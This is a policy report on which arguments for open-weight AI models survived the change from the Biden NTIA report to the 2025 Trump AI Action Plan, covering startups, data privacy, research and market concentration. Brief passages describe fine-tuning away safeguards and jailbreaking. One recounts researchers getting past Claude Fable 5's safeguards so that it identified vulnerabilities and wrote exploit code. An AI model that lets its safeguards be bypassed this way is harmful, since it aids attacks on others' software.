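# Which arguments for open-weight AI survived the 2025 change of US administration

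## Open weights, the two administrations and what counts as survival

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta, Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released such models. The Biden administration and the second Trump administration both favoured the practice. In 2024, Biden's officials argued that it helped innovation, competition, research and transparency, and wanted the government to keep watching the risks. In 2025, Trump's officials kept several of those arguments and gave new prominence to American values and rivalry with China.

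Support for open weights that rests on a finding of tolerable risk should weaken as the risk grows, but support based on a race with China may well strengthen then, because more capable models also raise the stakes of the race.

### What a developer gives away

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs in response to inputs. A large model has billions of weights. Training adjusts them over a vast number of examples, which is very expensive. Anyone with the trained weights and a powerful enough computer has most of what that money bought.

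The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, and receive only the answers. The developer can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse, close an account or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, produced the Biden administration's main study of the subject, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It describes how anyone who has the weights can modify the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new data, such as texts in a language that the developer neglected. They can also change it without new data, for example by storing the weights less precisely so that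 the model runs on cheaper machines, or by merging several models into one. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and the person who removes them can share the altered copy. Closed models have a milder version of this problem. Users can jailbreak them with carefully worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune them through an API, but the developer can still screen the data and the requests. NTIA found that such defences do not work reliably once the weights are public.

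Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it in private. This lets a hospital or a bank use the model on confidential records without sending them to anyone, but it also prevents the developer from seeing when a criminal uses it.

Developers cannot take back weights they have released. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but everyone who has already downloaded them keeps a copy and can share it. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to receive a takedown request. Very large models are somewhat easier to restrict, because their users tend to rent commercial data centres, which are exposed to legal pressure. NTIA nonetheless concluded that release "cannot feasibly be reversed".

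### Open-weight and open-source

"Open-source AI" is a stricter label than "open-weight AI", and its meaning is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves it for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. To qualify, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data may stay private if the developer cannot share them. When the initiative issued this definition in October 2024, Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed it but noted that the data requirements remained contentious.

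DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows how loosely people use terms such as "open source". DeepSeek (2025) announced it as "fully open-source" under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) classes it as open-weight and not truly open source, because DeepSeek withheld the training data. The Open Source Initiative is less strict and would accept a full description of the data instead.

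Some releases fall between open and closed. A developer may give weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. A company may also publish a base model and sell a closed product built on it.

The two administrations covered different sets of models. NTIA had to study "dual-use foundation models", which Biden's order defined as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The models also had to show, or be easily modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA conceded that many capable open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its remit. The Trump administration's 2025 text has no size threshold. It describes "open-source and open-weight" models together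 as models that anyone in the world can download and modify, which fits open-weight, the less demanding of the two terms.

### From October 2023 to July 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Section 4.6 dealt with open weights, and its opening sentence cited both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and report back with policy recommendations.

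NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report on 30 July 2024. The report advised against restricting open weights at that time but kept the option for later. It created no rule, and NTIA claimed no power to restrict anyone's model. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. A year later, though, Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) said the Biden administration had seemed less friendly to open models than the Trump administration.

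Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it in a single line, as one of 78 rescinded orders and memoranda. The order's stated objections are to diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and regulation in general. None is specific to AI, so the repeal alone is poor evidence of what the new administration thought about open weights.

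Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days later (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and have any that conflicted with the new policy suspended, revised or rescinded. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. Open weights do not come up in this order either.

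The result was the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Its named authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, in his second role as national security adviser. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in government, explained in Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan* that it lists steps agencies could take over one to three years with their existing money and legal authority. More than 10,000 people and organisations had answered the government's request for ideas.

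Like the NTIA report, the plan binds nobody outside government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that its key proposals "are just that — proposals". But on the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of it into effect, on data centre permits, exports of American AI technology and ideological bias in models the government buys. None was devoted to open models.

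### The reasons in the two texts

NTIA grouped the benefits of open weights under four headings. For public safety, it argued that they could strengthen cyber defence, let researchers outside the big companies study safety and find flaws, and make independent audits easier. For geopolitics, it argued that they could spread American models in place of competitors' models, improve relations with allies and developing countries, and steer AI towards democratic values. The societal benefits it listed were research for the public good, cheaper tools for entrepreneurs and artists, and better testing for bias and discrimination. For competition, innovation and research, it expected open weights to lower the cost of entering markets for AI applications, widen participation in research, and reduce many products' dependence on a handful of models.

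The Action Plan argues for open models in two short paragraphs, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It says that startups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to a vendor. It adds that academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. The plan also says that the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values", and that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

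Any comparison has to allow for the differences between the two documents. NTIA had orders to weigh risks against benefits. It wrote roughly fifty pages, drew heavily on what commenters had told it, and hedged nearly every benefit with "could". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio gave open weights two paragraphs, as one item in a 23-page programme. They may have left out an argument because they thought it was wrong or unhelpful, or because they had no room for it.

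### Where an argument can survive

An argument can persist in what a government writes, in what it does, or only among the companies, researchers and campaigners who keep making it. It can easily survive in one of these ways and not the others. The Action Plan warmly endorses open models, but four of the five actions it then recommends concern computing power, shared research facilities and a research strategy. Only the fifth names open models. It calls for NTIA, the agency that ran Biden's consultation, to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) notes that the plan also does not encourage the federal government itself to use open-source AI.

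This report judges each argument first by government texts, which give the clearest record, and then checks those texts against action and advocacy. There are four possible verdicts, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose an administration supports open weights because they help rural clinics, which can run a downloaded model on their own computers and avoid paying for a subscription.

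- **Carried over.** The next administration also cites rural clinics, and also because they save money. The conclusion and the premises are both intact.
- **Recast.** The next administration still cites rural clinics, but now because a clinic with its own copy could keep working if a foreign attack cut its connection. Evidence that subscriptions had become cheap would have damaged the old argument and leaves this one untouched.
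- **Dropped.** Clinics disappear from later government texts. Doctors' associations may go on making the case, and it may even be a good one.
- **Returned.** Clinics disappear for a year or two, and then a department revives the argument.

Telling the first two verdicts apart takes the most judgement, because officials often keep a phrase but change the reasoning behind it, or express the same idea in new words.

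### The coincidence of 20 January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and repealed Biden's order. There is no sign that the timing was more than chance, but it makes changes in the arguments easier to identify than to explain, because the NTIA report predates both the new officials and the new model, and the Action Plan postdates both. A new argument in the plan may reflect the new officials' convictions, or it may be what any administration would have written after a Chinese company gave away a model that Trump himself, as CSET recorded, said "should be a wake-up call".

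In July 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed in other countries. A year later Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, annotated the Action Plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) and observed that Chinese open-weight models were now ahead of American ones in both capability and use. A Democratic administration would also have had to deal with this change.

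If NTIA had already made an argument in 2024, neither the change of administration nor DeepSeek's release of R1 is needed to explain its presence in the plan. The plan also directs the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, which R1 could not plausibly have prompted. If NTIA's argument about testing models for bias is missing from the plan, the new officials are therefore the more likely cause.

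In June 2026, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the White House had changed its tone on AI safety after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed the intelligence community. Unlike in 2025, the administration had stayed the same, so a change of president cannot explain the shift.

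## Innovation, control of data and research access

Both the NTIA report and the Action Plan give three practical reasons to favour open weights: cheap entry for startups, private use of confidential data, and research that needs access to the model itself. None of these reasons depends on a view about China or an estimate of how dangerous the models are, so a new administration could easily keep them. The Action Plan leaves out most of the social purposes that NTIA had attached to them.

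### Cheap entry for startups

NTIA concluded in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report, that open weights lower the barrier to entry for small firms. It cited a figure of about $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, but copying a trained model costs far less. A startup that downloads the weights avoids the largest expense, training, and can spend its money on a product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a legal analysis tool.

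NTIA also considered how suppliers behave. A startup that uses a closed model through an API depends on a company that may also be its competitor, and that company can cut off a startup that threatens its business. A startup avoids this risk if it has its own copy of the weights.

The claim applied only to firms that build applications. NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on competition among developers of the most advanced models, because few companies can afford the computing power. It also warned that open weights might create the appearance of competition while a few firms still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

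NTIA valued low-cost entry partly for its social effects. It said small firms would compete on more even terms with large ones, "thereby diversifying and decentralizing the concentration of power". Communities too small or too specialised to interest a big AI company might get their own systems. NTIA also linked this benefit to international development and to narrowing the digital divide between countries.

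The Action Plan makes the innovation case for open models in one sentence. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the argument is that open models leave startups flexible and not "dependent on a closed model provider". The earlier references to diversity, small communities and developing countries are gone. The sentence also omits the cost of entry, although the plan implies it by describing open models as "freely available". Dependence on a supplier, which NTIA had mentioned in brackets, is now the main reason.

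The argument still counts as having survived, because NTIA and the White House both concluded that open weights help startups build products, and NTIA already held the premise that the White House stressed. However, the White House dropped NTIA's interest in who those startups are and whom they serve.

### What open models cost and who uses them

By 2026 there was good evidence that open-weight models were cheaper to use. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to models from many developers. The *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) counts the tokens that pass through this gateway. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. In June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. On those figures,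 the average token from an open-weight model cost a tenth as much as one from a closed model, or less.

The saving on any particular job may be smaller, because customers may send simple work in bulk to cheap models and keep the hard problems for expensive ones, and a weaker model may need more attempts at the same task. A single developer can also affect the totals. DeepSeek's models accounted for 22.6% of all tokens on the gateway, more than three-quarters of the open-weight share.

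Open models took a much larger share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models between requests. The investor Tunguz found that they produced 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed, in a snapshot online by 2 June 2026. Asplund reported in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models had grown since March from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage to more than half. The cheaper tokens cut what OpenRouter earned per token by about 60%.

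The gap between 29% and 69% shows how much the figure depends on whose requests are sampled. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch quickly, and Tunguz cautioned that it is "not the whole AI economy". Its data excludes large companies that buy directly from one closed vendor.

These figures support the premise that open weights are cheap and show that developers responded to the price. They do not count startups, so they cannot show that more companies entered the market as a result. They also give little evidence on whether American open models were the ones that helped. In July 2025, Interconnects published *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a line-by-line commentary on the Action Plan by someone who had helped a research institute write its advice to the White House. The commentary observed that most startups using open models were building on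 Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models.

### Data that cannot go to a vendor

Many organisations hold data that laws, contracts or ordinary caution prevent them from sharing. A closed model normally requires sending data to the developer or one of its partners, so an open-weight model that these organisations run themselves may be the only capable model they can use for some of their work.

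According to NTIA, organisations that control their own models have "more control over sensitive data used in fine-tuning" and avoid the delays and privacy concerns that can come with an API. It thought this might matter most to health care and education providers. It also listed control over a system's biases as an advantage.

The White House wrote that firms and public bodies often hold sensitive records that they "cannot send to closed model vendors". NTIA had described the benefit as a matter of degree, but the White House presented it as a necessity. It also used governments as its example instead of hospitals and schools, and no longer mentioned control over bias. But the reasoning about confidentiality is the same, and this argument survived the change of administration more intact than those about startups and research.

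The argument for control of data also gained some support from a closed developer's policy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study and block attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A developer that watches for misuse has to look at what its customers send, and has more reason to do so as its models become more capable. An organisation that cannot let an outside company hold its records may therefore find the most powerful closed models the hardest to use.

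An open-weight model gives this protection only to organisations that run it themselves. A firm that uses DeepSeek's model through Vercel or OpenRouter sends its data to outside companies, much as it would with a closed model. The usage figures from those two services are therefore evidence about price, not privacy. Private use is hard to count because no intermediary sees the requests. In 2025, Interconnects offered only a general impression that open models were slowly becoming more common in fields with sensitive data, such as health care.

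The Alliance for Trust in AI told NTIA that even people who had the weights still faced significant barriers to running and modifying large models. The American Civil Liberties Union and its co-signatories pointed out that most users would need a cloud company to host open models at scale, and that nothing obliged the major cloud companies to do so. A hospital that runs an open model on rented cloud machines has more control than it would have over a closed model, but it still depends on a vendor.

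### When the government interrupted two closed models

Dependence on a closed provider was a fairly abstract worry until June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

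Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify some software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

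On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

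Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. It tested other models with the technique from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing the problem down. It also said the government's letter had given no specific details of the security concern, which left outsiders with little to compare with Anthropic's account.

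The order showed that customers of a closed model can lose access overnight. NTIA had considered the possibility of a supplier cutting off a rival, and the White House had recommended open models as a protection against dependence on a closed provider. In June the provider wanted to keep serving its customers, but the administration that had made that recommendation ordered it to stop. An order of this kind would have had much less effect on a model whose weights were already on customers' own computers, because the developer could not have switched it off.

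It is less clear that customers moved to open models because of the episode. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, a wire story from July, quotes two founders who saw it as a reason to consider them. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI said that relying on one leading model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable". Haitham Mengad, whose startup makes tools for composing music, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Both reactions are believable, but two founders' comments are limited evidence of a wider shift.

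The story's main statistic is the fall in Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share on OpenRouter, from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order of 12 June. Tunguz's 69.1% figure was also online before the order, and Asplund dated the start of the rise of Chinese open models to March. Vercel's June figures cover the interruption, but they are monthly totals, so they don't separate the days before 12 June from those after.

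Other developments were also pushing customers toward open models. Closed models were becoming more expensive to use. The Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new GPT-5.6, which gave buyers another reason to doubt that they could rely on closed models.

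The interruption itself probably also had only a small effect. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, and they could switch to an older Claude model more easily than to another company's. Fable 5 also did not dominate Anthropic's sales once it was back. Using data from Ramp, a corporate card company, Tunguz estimated that Fable 5 took 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after its launch. Ramp's breakdown for July, which the programmer Willison reproduced, draws on the bills of 70,000 companies and puts the older Opus 4.8 first, with 28% of spending on Anthropic's models. Willison thought the figures supported the idea that Fable 5's price had held it back.

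Michels said that large companies used to choose a single AI supplier and that now "no one buys only one". The evidence fits this description better than it fits a mass move away from closed models. Price had already led many companies to try an open model, and the interruption probably gave companies another reason to keep one in reserve.

### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model through an API sees only its inputs and outputs. That is enough for many purposes. A chemist, for example, can test a model's suggestions for an experiment without knowing how it produced them. But a researcher generally needs the weights to trace how a model reached an answer, to retrain it and observe what changes, or to repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Universities cannot afford to train comparable models, so they depend on developers to publish weights.

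NTIA made a modest version of this claim, saying that "some research may require or otherwise benefit from deeper levels of access". It added that open weights had encouraged new tests for models and let independent researchers reproduce and check one another's results. It also gave the research social and protective aims, such as studying bias, improving auditing and working on safety. It expected a wider range of researchers to help ensure that developers considered "a diverse range of equities, perspectives, and societal impacts".

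The Action Plan calls open models "essential for academic research", which often relies on a model's weights and training data for "scientifically rigorous experiments". The new officials kept the argument that academics need the weights and made it stronger, but they dropped the argument that society needs the weights to test models for bias. They also left out auditing and diverse perspectives. These omissions match the plan's instruction to remove references to diversity from federal guidance on AI risk, so lack of space probably does not fully explain them.

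NTIA had also listed training data among the things that determine how useful published weights are. The plan does not ask developers to publish either weights or training data, and leaves that decision to them. Elsewhere, it recommends requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work. This requirement would not apply to the companies whose models the researchers study.

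Some advocates make stronger claims than either administration did. In May 2026 the startup Reflection AI, which wants to become the leading American developer of open-weight models, agreed to supply models to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the claim "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." Reflection has a commercial interest in this claim. It is plausible for research into how models work, but a scientist who uses a model as a tool, such as a chemist, can often manage without the weights.

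NTIA warned that the net benefit of open weights to research could be limited without computing power and training data. In 2024 it noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA also said that developers of open models generally do not see how people use them, so they lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. It added that reliance on open models might weaken the incentive to invest in expensive research.

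Interconnects warned that if the government provides computing power but nobody releases strong open models, academics could have plenty of machines and only outdated models to study. It called for "fully open" models, which would come with their training data. A lack of open models is harder for the government to fix than a lack of computing power, because it can buy computer time, but the plan leaves companies to decide what they publish.

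### What the government promised and did

The main federal response to the shortage of computing power is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data, models and software for researchers. NTIA cited a January 2023 request for $2.6 billion over six years to build it, and compared this with the more than $7 billion Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024. In July 2025, Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* described NAIRR as still a pilot project at the National Science Foundation, but with support from both parties in Congress.

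The Trump administration adopted the project. The Action Plan promised researchers more access to private companies' computing power, models and data through the pilot. It also promised a "lean and sustainable" operation that could serve a growing number of researchers. It specified no funding for either promise, and "lean" suggests a smaller scale than the 2023 request.

The plan also called for a better market in computing power. Interconnects explained that a startup or laboratory that wants a thousand specialised chips at a good price often has to commit for two or three years. The White House proposed spot and forward markets like those for commodities, where buyers can pay for immediate use or fix a price for later use.

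These measures help researchers study existing models more than they help anyone build new ones. NAIRR gives small amounts of computing power to many groups, and Interconnects warned that spreading computing power across all of academia leaves too little in any one place to train a strong model. NAIRR also provided researchers with credits for using models through APIs, which are useful but don't help someone who needs the weights.

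The plan set no date, budget or target for the meetings at which NTIA was to promote open models to small firms. Interconnects welcomed the idea but expected it to be harder to carry out than the rest. It thought the meetings might increase the supply of open models as well as demand, since American companies release few of them partly because doing so brings in little business, and more customers might change that. The growth in open models' use during 2026 would be weak evidence that such meetings worked, because the price difference is enough to explain it.

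The Energy Department has gone further than the plan did by commissioning its own open model. The model is part of the Genesis Mission, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes as a department-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. On 22 July 2026 the department and the American company Arcee AI announced the model, Genesis-Science-1, which is open-weight and designed for science. On 7 August the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, and Genesis-Science-1 is to be its first model (Department of Energy, 2026). The department invited outside organisations to provide open-weight models, contribute scientific training data, or adapt the results to particular fields. The first deadlines were 14 and 25 August, and more are expected every three months.

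The official reasons combine all three practical arguments. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, a laboratory may need to run a model inside its own infrastructure, adapt it to a specialised field, avoid permanent dependence on an outside API, and "preserve a specific version for years". The last reason states the research argument more precisely than the Action Plan did, since a scientist cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its vendor has replaced. The department also conceded that a laboratory holding the weights still needs evaluations, audit logs and limits on what the model may do. A laboratory that runs its own model has to provide these itself.

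The launch announcement is closer to NTIA's language than the Action Plan is. The announcement gives its aim as "lowering barriers to advanced AI capabilities for the public good", which restores some of the social purpose that the White House had left out a year earlier, but it does not return to the arguments about bias or diversity.

Arcee plans to train the model on reconstructions of real scientific work, which it calls workbenches. A researcher may inherit an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory records, and must decide which results to trust and what to run next. The model will have to carry such a project from plan to report, recover when its tools fail, and leave a record that another scientist can inspect. People will still approve decisions about safety, security, publication and resource use. Arcee's experience includes Trinity Large, an open-weight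 model with 400 billion parameters.

The launch announcement gives no budget. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) states that the company has secured the computing power and will do the training. For the Genesis Mission as a whole, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Neither figure measures spending on open models. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

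When the initiative opened in August 2026, Genesis-Science-1 was still in development. The department says the release will consist of the weights, a technical report, and public versions of the workbenches and demonstrations. The list omits the training data, although the Action Plan had said that academic research often relies on access to both weights and training data. The omission would matter to a scientist who wanted to know whether the model had derived an answer or reproduced it from the training data.

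## Competition and the concentration of power

A startup that downloads a model's weights gains some protection from its supplier. Many advocates make the larger claim that open weights stop a few companies from controlling AI. Biden's officials made versions of this argument in July 2024. The White House left most of it out of the Action Plan a year later, and more than 200 companies and groups took it up again in July 2026.

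### From the cost of copying to political power

NTIA compared AI models with television shows and books, which are expensive to make and cheap to copy. If training costs $100 million, a developer with 100 million customers must recover $1 from each, while a rival with one million customers must recover $100. The larger firm can charge less than the smaller one, or spend the difference on a better model and win still more customers. NTIA warned that AI markets might end up dominated by one firm or a few.

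When a model's weights are published, other firms can use it without paying to train it, so small companies can compete with much larger ones. Advocates conclude that power over AI spreads as more firms enter the market.

That conclusion combines claims about applications, model makers and politics, and evidence for one provides little support for the others. The claim about competition among applications is the easiest to defend. A firm that sells a legal research tool needs a good enough model and affordable computing power, and open weights supply the model.

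Competition between model makers is harder to create. An open-weight model can take customers from a closed one, which limits what the closed model's developer can charge. But a firm that downloads the weights does not gain the computing power, data and engineers needed to train the next model. Open weights could therefore lower prices while the same few companies continue to train all the leading models.

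Political power over AI includes deciding what a widely used system will refuse to do, cutting off a user, and shaping the laws that govern the industry. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to cut anyone off from it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters see it as a strength that no single company controls who uses an open model or how. But publishing weights does little to limit lobbying or to spread the ownership of data centres, so thousands of competing applications could still run on computers that three companies own.

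The same economics makes it unclear who will pay for training. If anyone may host a model, competition drives its price towards the cost of running it, so the developer cannot recover the cost of training by selling access. A company that keeps publishing models that are expensive to train must expect to gain in some other way, perhaps by selling chips or cloud services, weakening a rival, or drawing customers to a better closed model.

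### The official case in July 2024

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. On 10 July 2024, staff in its Office of Technology published a blog post, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". They expected open weights to promote innovation, competition and consumer choice and to reduce costs, but warned that lower barriers would also help scammers. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, quoted these passages with approval in *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (2024) and praised the FTC for choosing to "publicly celebrate, rather than stigmatize" open weights. Jung also opposed a California bill that would have created a new state agency for AI, so the competition argument had some appeal in 2024 to people who wanted less AI regulation.

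Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and the heads of three other competition authorities issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* on 23 July 2024 (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They warned that a few companies might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need, and feared that large technology firms would use partnerships and investments to neutralise potential competitors. They did not mention open weights, so their concern about concentration did not depend on any view of openness.

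Khan made the connection two days later, in a speech at Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. She said that open weights could free startups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers" (Khan, 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). A startup with its own copy of a model is less exposed to sudden price increases by the developer of a closed model. Her precedent was Linux, the free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN.

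She attached conditions that later advocates have mostly left out. A company may use openness to attract developers and then close its product once they depend on it, a strategy she called "open-first, closed-later". The FTC had accused Meta of something similar in a lawsuit, alleging that it let outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later restricted those that challenged it. She also worried about licences, because a developer can publish weights on terms that forbid using them to compete. She called openness "just one way" to help startups, and also listed the FTC's rule against noncompete clauses, its lawsuit to block the chip company Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

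Khan saw "tremendous potential" for competition at every level of the industry. NTIA was more doubtful. In its report of 30 July, it repeated the FTC staff's sentence about competition and choice, but it expected the benefit to reach applications and not the market for the most advanced models.

Events have since weakened part of that judgement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A published model can evidently put pressure on the leading closed developers. But Kimi K3's developer could train a model of that size, so its success does not show that a small firm can become such a developer by downloading someone else's weights. The cost of computing power, on which NTIA based its doubt, is still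 an obstacle.

### Reliance on the same model

NTIA also considered "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products depend on one or a few models. If banks, employers and landlords all screen applicants with software built on the same model, and that model underrates a certain kind of applicant, those people will be refused everywhere. The dangers NTIA listed included the persistent exclusion of some communities, technical failures that spread through the whole system, and a centralisation of cultural power.

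Open weights could reduce these dangers by giving companies more models to build on. But NTIA noted that a single open model might become so popular that it created a monoculture of its own. By 2026, DeepSeek's large share of open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway was some sign of this, though one gateway may not be typical.

Relying on a popular open model is still different from relying on one closed developer, because nobody can switch off every copy and each user can retrain their own. But every copy starts with the same flaws, and the developer cannot repair copies it does not control. Most of a society's software could therefore make the same mistakes even if control of the model were spread very widely.

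### How openness can help the largest firms

The best-known critique of the anti-concentration argument, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), predates all of these official texts. It notes that many of those lobbying hardest to exempt open-source AI from regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, were large technology companies, the firms that openness was supposed to threaten.

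Part of their case is that even the most open projects usually rent computing power from large technology companies and need money to prepare data and write documentation. Outsiders can build on a finished model, but they had no part in what Widder and colleagues call the "editorial" decisions of training. Serving a large model to many users is also expensive, even when its weights are free.

Companies also have strategic reasons to release model weights. A company that gives away a widely used tool can set the standards that other people build to, and it benefits from their improvements without paying for them. NTIA cited a similar point about TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free software for building AI that came from Google and Facebook. As more engineers learn a company's tools, the company can more easily hire people who already know its systems. It can also still charge some users. Meta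 released the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023 but asked the largest cloud companies to pay.

The three authors thought a level playing field would require openness, but that openness alone could not create one and, without checks on large companies, might concentrate power further. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, likewise rejected the idea that open weights were a panacea for democratising AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and its co-signatories told NTIA that large developers might withdraw their commitment to openness once they had benefited enough from it, knowing that smaller developers could not carry on alone.

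IBM answered some of this in its comment to NTIA, arguing that open models spare companies and research institutions of every size a potentially prohibitive initial expense. That is true of firms that build on finished models, but the critics had already granted it. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, gave a better answer by calling for open weights along with public computing resources and commercially available data, so that new developers could train their own models. Its proposal accepts the critics' account of what is scarce and asks the government to supply some of it.

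The permanence of release is another answer, at least to Khan's fear of "open-first, closed-later". Facebook could cut off an app because the app needed a live connection to Facebook. Meta cannot cut off a startup that has already downloaded its weights. It can keep its next model private, and the old one will gradually fall behind, but the startup would have more time to look for a replacement than an app developer has when a platform shuts it out.

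The market has also changed since the critique appeared in August 2023. Widder and colleagues wrote that only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 count against the strong form of that claim, because they show that companies other than the leading American ones can build such models. They do not undermine the strategic part of the critique, because a newcomer can also give away a model to gain a following and later close its successor.

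### What was left after January 2025

The Action Plan keeps one part of the argument, independence from a closed provider, which Khan had also wanted for startups. Its two paragraphs on open models do not address whether AI is becoming an oligopoly or whether open weights could prevent that. The plan also leaves out monoculture. Its proposal for a better market in computing power addresses a shortage that worried Khan, but it would change how companies buy computer time without addressing the sellers' market power.

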